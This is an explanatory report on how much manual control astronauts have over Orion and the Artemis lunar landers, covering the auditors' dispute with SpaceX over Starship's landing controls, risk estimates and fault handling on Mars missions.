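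Three days into the flight, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns flying Orion in deep space. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4* reports that they spent 41 minutes testing two thruster modes, one with six degrees of freedom, which let them turn and move the capsule, and one with three.

Controllers cancelled a third practice session on 8 April. Dicht's *Artemis II Mission Day 8 Recap April 8* attributes this to a problem with liquid oxygen pressure in the service module. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* says managers wanted to keep the capsule steady for a test of the propulsion system. The two explanations are compatible, and in both a technical issue took priority over the practice.

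These sessions provide good evidence that trained pilots can fly a properly working Orion precisely in space. The flight provides little evidence of how a takeover would go in an emergency, because the pilots knew when they would take over, nothing had failed, and they did not have to make contact with the upper stage.

### Rescues and the flights nobody counts

Famous takeovers overrepresent flights on which automation failed, because uneventful automatic dockings get little attention. Starliner also had thruster failures on both of its earlier, uncrewed test flights, and on one of them it still reached the station and docked automatically. A thruster failure therefore does not always require a pilot, though the crew may still have been needed in 2024, when the failures were serious enough to stop the capsule from moving forward.

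The record also includes two different uses of manual control, as a backup for automation and as a replacement for it. Suppose an automatic system fails on 1 docking in 100, and a pilot who takes over saves 9 in 10 of those. Together they would fail on 1 docking in 1,000. If the same pilot flew every docking and failed on 1 in 100, there would be 10 failures in 1,000, the same as with automation alone. These invented figures show how Toru could be a sensible backup at 200 m and a poor replacement for Kurs at 6 km.

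Most of these crews also had help from Earth within seconds. If each of the five thruster tests on Starliner had needed two exchanges with Houston, the signals alone would have taken between 1 and 7.5 hours at Mars distances. To run the tests themselves, the crew would have needed pressure readings that their displays lacked and the authority to change the software's settings. The clearest successes by people acting without Earth's help were Armstrong's steering and the sealing of Spektr, and in both cases somebody had seen the danger through a window. A crew could not see a corrupted file or a slow leak inside a pipe that way.

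The cases are too few and too different to give a success rate for takeovers. A better record would include every flight with a manual option and show how often crews used it and how often a pilot's input made things worse. Spacecraft already record most of this, so operators could publish it without new flights.

### What Artemis III will test

NASA's next crewed Orion flight should add a few dockings to that record. In 2027, four astronauts will test operations in low Earth orbit with future Moon landers, according to NASA (2026). Orion is to dock with vehicles from both SpaceX and Blue Origin on a flight that should last 14 days, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Plans 2027 Orion Docking Tests Ahead of Planned 2028 Moon Landing* (2026). Wall (2026) notes in *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* that NASA had not set a firm launch date in October.

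No Orion has ever docked with another spacecraft. On Artemis II, Glover stopped about 9 m from an empty rocket stage, whereas the Artemis III crew will have to dock with two different vehicles, each with its own control system. Both spacecraft can fire thrusters as they meet, and one could keep firing after they have joined, as Nauka did. Engineers will need to check that each vehicle's software detects docking and stops controlling the vehicle's orientation when it should. Matthew Williams (2026) reports in *NASA's Artemis III Lander Test Will be a "Dress Rehearsal"* that teams on the ground will also practise.

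Signals to low Earth orbit take well under a second, so the flight will test how a crew docks without quick advice only if controllers deliberately delay their replies, as researchers did in the mock-up habitat. This would be easy to add. The crew could make one approach with a simulated delay of several seconds, and controllers could break in if the approach became unsafe.

The mission also won't test the hardest question about authority, because neither vehicle will descend to the Moon with people aboard. NASA plans uncrewed demonstrations there before the first crewed landing, Artemis IV, which it hopes to fly in 2028. It has not yet chosen that mission's lander, and the dispute over manual control of SpaceX's Starship continues. Under current plans, no crew will have a chance to take over one of these landers above the lunar surface before the first crewed landing attempt.

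## Audits, risk assessments and expert judgement on crew control

NASA has to decide how much control crews will have over the next Moon landers before anyone has landed in one, so it must rely on written rules, risk estimates and the opinions of engineers, auditors and former astronauts. The sharpest public disagreement is over Starship, the lander SpaceX is developing for the Artemis programme.

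### The dispute over Starship's controls

On 10 March 2026, NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, published report IG-26-004 on the contracts for crewed lunar landers. SpaceX is adapting its Starship rocket, which will stand 171 feet (52 m) tall on the Moon. Blue Origin is building Blue Moon Mark 2, which will be about 53 feet (16 m) tall. Under fixed-price contracts, the companies design and own the landers and NASA buys the landings. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* stresses that NASA is still responsible for the crew's safety.

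NASA requires crewed vehicles to offer manual control in every phase of flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS, Raises Concerns About Crew* (2026) reports that auditors found NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets this requirement. The requirement exempts launch through the atmosphere and vehicles that cannot be steered, but neither exemption covers a powered descent to the Moon.

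The auditors also reported that NASA's tracking of the problem showed "a worsening trend". NASA programmes usually score a risk by how likely it is and how bad the result would be, and revise the score as work proceeds. A score can worsen because engineers have found a new danger, or because a deadline is closer and the problem remains unsolved. The trend is therefore good evidence that the two sides were not converging, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the lander is.

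The auditors were worried about the deadline set by the critical design review, at which engineers approve the detailed design. A pilot needs hand controllers, displays, a view of the ground and software that accepts the pilot's commands. Adding these after the review could mean moving equipment, rewriting flight software and repeating tests. The auditors warned that without an agreement by then, the design might "lock in automation as the only available landing method" or need major changes late in development. They also thought that, to stay on schedule, SpaceX might then ask NASA to waive the requirement.

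### NASA's case for manual control

NASA's case rests partly on Apollo. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an opinion article critical of Starship, repeats the auditors' point that crews used manual control on all six Apollo landings. It also quotes their warning that limits on the crew's ability to intervene could lead to the loss of the crew or mission. The six landings are good evidence that trained pilots can land on the Moon, but weaker evidence that a modern lander needs a pilot. Apollo's software had no information about rocks, whereas a lander today can carry detailed maps and sensors that look for hazards.

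A better argument for the rule is that nobody can verify a safety estimate for a lander that has never flown. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives the limits for the first two Artemis landings as a 1-in-40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. It compares these with 1 in 10 for Apollo and 1 in 70 for the space shuttle. The shuttle's figure reflects the loss of two crews in 135 flights, but Apollo's can only be an estimate, since all 11 of its crewed flights brought their astronauts home.

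A risk estimate for a new lander leaves out any failure that nobody listed. Flights could expose such an omission, but showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 40 would take 119 successful missions in a row. Manual control offers some protection when the estimate is wrong, and NASA can require it without knowing the size of the error.

The crew would also have few other ways to survive a bad landing. Spaceflight Now reports that NASA could not rescue astronauts stranded in space or on the Moon. The auditors describe manual control as part of "an essential crew survival strategy", according to a news story on ArcaMax. They criticise NASA's survival analyses for stopping once the immediate threat has passed. A lander that came to rest at a steep angle, for example, might leave its crew alive but unable to take off.

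### SpaceX's case for automation

Published accounts of the audit contain little of SpaceX's reasoning. ArcaMax quotes the auditors as saying that the two sides disagree on whether the company is "meeting the intent" of the requirement, which implies that SpaceX thinks it is. Neither SpacePolicyOnline nor The Space Review describes the controls the company proposes. These could include a stick that lets the pilot fly anywhere, which NASA's rule would accept, or only a menu of alternative landing sites, which it would not.

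An outsider can still make a case for relying on software, although SpaceX might argue it differently. The company has landed hundreds of Falcon rocket boosters without a pilot, using satellite navigation to reach flat, surveyed pads and ships. This record is strong evidence that SpaceX can control a rocket precisely during landing, but little evidence that it can find safe ground on the Moon.

Another argument is the auditors' warning that Starship's momentum could tip the tall lander over after touchdown. Slopes near the lunar south pole can reach 20 degrees, while NASA's limit for the lander's tilt is 8 degrees. For example, a lander with its feet 6 m from its centre line and its centre of mass 15 m above the ground would tip over while standing still at about 22 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 6/15.

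If the lander is also drifting downhill when its feet catch, its motion can carry it past that point. Treating its mass as a single point, the sideways speed needed to tip it on the Moon is about:

| Slope | Speed that would tip the lander |
|---|---|
| Level | 2.1 metres per second |
| 8 degrees | 1.3 metres per second |
| 20 degrees | 0.2 metres per second |

A pilot surrounded by dust could easily miss a drift of 0.2 metres per second, and Armstrong had trouble judging his sideways speed on Apollo 11. Software with a good velocity sensor should do better in the last few metres of the descent. Slopes are also hard to judge by eye when the Sun is near the horizon, so a laser scanner would probably be better than a pilot at telling an 8-degree slope from a 12-degree one.

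The pilot's view from Starship may also be poor, because the crew compartment is at the top. The crew elevator sits just below the cabin, about 115 feet (35 m) above the ground. If a window let the pilot look down as far as 60 degrees below the horizontal, the closest visible ground at touchdown would be about 20 m away. To see the ground under the lander's feet, the pilot would need cameras whose images bypassed the software's hazard detection.

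These are good reasons to let software handle the final touchdown, but weaker reasons to stop the crew from steering earlier in the descent, when a pilot might notice that the software had misread the ground.

SpaceX could also point out that the uncrewed test landing must rely on automation. If it succeeds, the software will have landed on the Moon once, but the first crew to use the manual controls would be flying an untested mode. Engineers could reduce this drawback by sending a pilot's commands, recorded in a simulator, through the uncrewed lander's manual control system. They could do this while the lander was still high above the surface, with the automatic system ready to take over. This would test how the lander responds to a pilot's inputs, though not how a pilot would react to the view.

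### The Crew Dragon waiver

SpacePolicyOnline reports that NASA previously waived its manual-control requirement for Crew Dragon, the SpaceX capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station, after the company had spent years flying a cargo version. The waiver evidently did not remove all manual control, because the astronaut Doug Hurley flew the capsule by touchscreen in tests on its first crewed flight in 2020. According to NASA OIG, Crew Dragon received its human rating that year and has since flown 12 crewed missions.

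The auditors object to using this as a precedent mainly because Starship will not have a comparable record before it carries people to the Moon. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing from each company. A lander that crashes on one landing in three would still have a two-in-three chance of passing that test.

The cargo flights tested much of the navigation and propulsion for Crew Dragon, but not the last few metres of its approach to the station. The original cargo capsule flew close to the station and waited for astronauts to catch it with a robotic arm. SpaceX first demonstrated automatic docking in 2019, on an uncrewed test of the crew capsule.

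A capsule that has trouble near the station can usually back away and try again, but a lander close to the surface cannot retreat as easily. NASA could therefore reasonably demand more evidence before waiving manual control for a lander than it did for a capsule, even if both had flown equally often.

The uncrewed test will also differ from the crewed mission. SpacePolicyOnline reports that the test landers do not have to carry life-support equipment or airlocks, and that Starship can leave out its elevator, so the test landers will not weigh the same as the crewed ones. If the crewed version were 10% heavier, the same engine thrust would accelerate it about 9% less, and engineers would have to adjust the autopilot after its only test. NASA officials told the auditors that they left out the life-support equipment after weighing risk, cost and schedule.

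The auditors recommended that NASA review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that might apply to the lunar landers, and NASA agreed. The review might show that automation worked well enough on Crew Dragon to justify another waiver, or that NASA granted the first one because of experience that Starship lacks, which would weaken the case for another.

### What has changed since March 2026

The auditors finished their report before NASA announced on 27 February that Artemis III would stay in Earth orbit and Artemis IV would make the first landing. The new plan gives NASA an extra flight before the landing. In May, however, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* reported that NASA and SpaceX still disagreed about whether the crew would be able to override the automated systems during descent.

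In *NASA’s Human Landing System*, Creech lists crew-in-the-loop testing and joint simulations by NASA and the companies among the programme's recent work. His schedule for SpaceX includes tests of operations inside a flight-like crew compartment at the company's Texas site. These tests could show whether astronauts can reach the controls and understand the displays, but their value for the dispute over crew control depends on whether pilots also practise taking over during a failing descent.

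Blue Origin had not made its key decisions on manual control when the auditors wrote their report. In May, NASA announced that a full-size mock-up of the Blue Moon cabin was ready at its centre in Houston. Astronauts will use the mock-up to practise mission scenarios and give the designers feedback. NASA expects it to develop into an interactive simulator. Creech's schedule for Blue Origin between late 2026 and early 2028 includes a critical design review for the 2028 landing and the final release of the flight software. The company therefore has a chance to test its manual controls with astronauts before it finalises the design.

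It may not have much spare time, however. isstracker.pl's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development* quotes the auditors as saying that nearly half of the official requests for action from a preliminary design review, apparently Blue Origin's, were still open more than a year later. These included reducing the vehicle's mass, which would make it harder to add equipment or fuel for a pilot.

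NASA says Blue Origin will fly its planned crew cabin on Artemis III, while SpaceX will fly the version of Starship that its lander is based on. jatan.space's *Artemis III, test like you won’t fly?* says astronauts will not enter Starship after docking. The flight can therefore provide evidence about how Orion docks with Starship, but not about how astronauts would control Starship from inside.

CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (October 2026) reported that NASA would choose between the landers only after testing. If Blue Moon flew first, NASA could postpone the decision on Starship's controls without resolving the disagreement. Keeping both landers in contention also gives NASA some bargaining power, because SpaceX could lose the first landing if its design did not satisfy the agency.

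### What the safety panel recommends

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, wants the agency to re-examine the plan for Artemis IV. Panel member Charlie Precourt gave the reasons on 22 October, as Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*. The landers are new, need refuelling in space, and will land in much harder terrain than Apollo did. NASA requires only one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, and does not require the test lander to return to lunar orbit.

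These concerns matter for crew control because Precourt, a former astronaut, also expects the landers to have fewer options for aborting than Apollo's did. If a crew cannot safely return to orbit during part of the descent, steering to a better site may be the only way to avoid a bad one. Manual control would then be more valuable, but pilots would also need more fuel and practice because a mistake would be harder to recover from.

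In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was concerned that delays to Starship might leave astronauts without enough time or facilities to train on the controls, according to The Space Review. Without enough training, a crew could be badly prepared to use even excellent manual controls. NASA should therefore specify how much landing practice a crew needs, and delay the flight if the simulator arrives too late to provide it.

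SpaceX has publicly addressed other parts of the panel's criticism. Precourt said the panel had heard that Starship would need 22 launches to supply its propellant. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on X that it would need 6 to 8. An outsider cannot easily tell which estimate is right, but a refuelling test will provide evidence about the number of launches long before any flight provides evidence about manual control.

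### Interests behind the judgements

The auditors can see internal documents and risk records that the public cannot, so their account of the disagreement deserves considerable trust. Their judgement is less authoritative on whether manual control would make this lander safer. Auditors can check whether a vehicle meets a rule, but it takes experiments to find out whether the rule improves the outcome. They also risk more criticism for missing a danger than for asking NASA to be too careful.

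SpaceX has reasons to resist late changes. Under a fixed-price contract, it has to pay for much of the extra work itself. The Space Review puts the contract at $2.9 billion and Starship's development cost at more than $15 billion so far, so NASA is paying for less than a fifth of the vehicle. That makes it harder for NASA to insist on features SpaceX doesn't want. The test flights SpaceX pays for also give it knowledge of the vehicle that nobody else has, and it may have sound technical reasons for preferring automation.

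NASA's managers have conflicting interests. They are responsible for the crew's safety, but its administrator, Jared Isaacman, wants a landing before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China lands its own astronauts. NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026) quotes the auditors' conclusion that SpaceX's lander would miss even a June 2027 landing date. Managers will find a waiver more attractive as the deadline approaches.

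The safety panel's report for 2025 attributes part of the problem to early fixed-price contracts. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* describes the panel's view that these contracts blurred the responsibilities of NASA and industry and weakened NASA's technical oversight. The Starliner investigators found similar confusion over authority in the months after the capsule docked. NASA could avoid a repeat by naming in advance who will decide on any waiver and publishing the evidence that person would need to see.

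The critics have preferences too. Precourt's experience as an astronaut gives him a good understanding of a crew's needs, but may also incline him to trust pilots. The Space Review's article argues for replacing Starship with a simpler lander for the first mission, so making the dispute look as serious as possible helps its case. It says Apollo crews "had" to use manual controls on all six landings, although nobody knows how many the software could have completed by itself.

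### Urgent faults on the way to Mars

The dispute near the Moon is about whether the crew can overrule the software, but a crew on the way to Mars may need much more help than the software can give. NASA has formally identified a risk that astronauts with less support from Earth will be unable to deal with an unexpected critical fault.

The main numerical evidence comes from past faults. Parisi counted 33 urgent incidents of unknown origin. If that count covers about 20 years of operating the space station, such faults occurred about 1.65 times a year. At that rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five. If the faults occurred independently, the chance of having none would be less than 1%.

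A Mars ship would differ from the station in ways that could change this rate considerably. The station is larger and has more equipment to break. If a Mars ship had only a quarter as many difficult faults, its crew could expect 1.2 in three years, with a 71% chance of at least one. But the ship would be newer than the station was for most of its life, and new equipment often has undiscovered design faults. The crew also could not receive spare parts from Earth. The extrapolation is therefore good evidence that a crew should prepare for such a fault, but the expected number is very uncertain.

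Faults classed as "urgent" can also have very different deadlines, and the crew would have the least outside help with one that left them only an hour. If a fifth of the 33 faults left that little time, a three-year mission with faults at the station's rate would still have about a 63% chance of at least one such fault. NASA could make its count more useful by publishing how much time was available in each incident and how long the specialists took to find the cause.

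Counting faults doesn't show how often a crew would fail to solve them. If a mission is expected to have five difficult faults, the crew could fail to solve only about 1 in 500 such faults to keep the chance of losing the ship to one near 1%. Confirming that success rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 simulated faults without a failure, which is more than any habitat study could provide. Designers also have to make fatal faults rarer or slower to develop.

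Diagnosis assistants such as Daphne-AT would help least with faults missing from their records. A more capable AI system might reason about those faults from the ship's design, much as specialists on Earth do. Before giving such a system authority to act, engineers could test it on past space station incidents, as long as it had not already learned the answers from public reports.

### Testing the experts

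When nobody has flown the mission, experts can identify dangers that a model omits and estimate probabilities. One person who notices a real omission may be right even if everyone else disagrees. Probability estimates deserve trust only if the experts have been accurate on similar questions before. A vote among engineers on whether software can land safely by itself would mostly measure opinion in the profession.

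Researchers can check the accuracy of experts by asking them for probabilities before an event and scoring the answers afterwards. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An engineer who gave a landing a 90% chance of success would score 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. Researchers would learn little about the engineer's judgement from one landing, but with several dozen predictions they could begin to tell careful experts from overconfident ones.

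Before the tests leading up to Artemis IV, NASA could ask its own engineers, outside pilots and both companies to predict the size of each landing error, the number of false hazard warnings and the share of simulated failures that pilots will handle successfully. Each person would submit predictions privately, so that senior colleagues did not sway the rest. NASA could compare the predictions with the results before it had to decide on a waiver, which would give it a better reason than rank or reputation to trust one group's judgement over another's.
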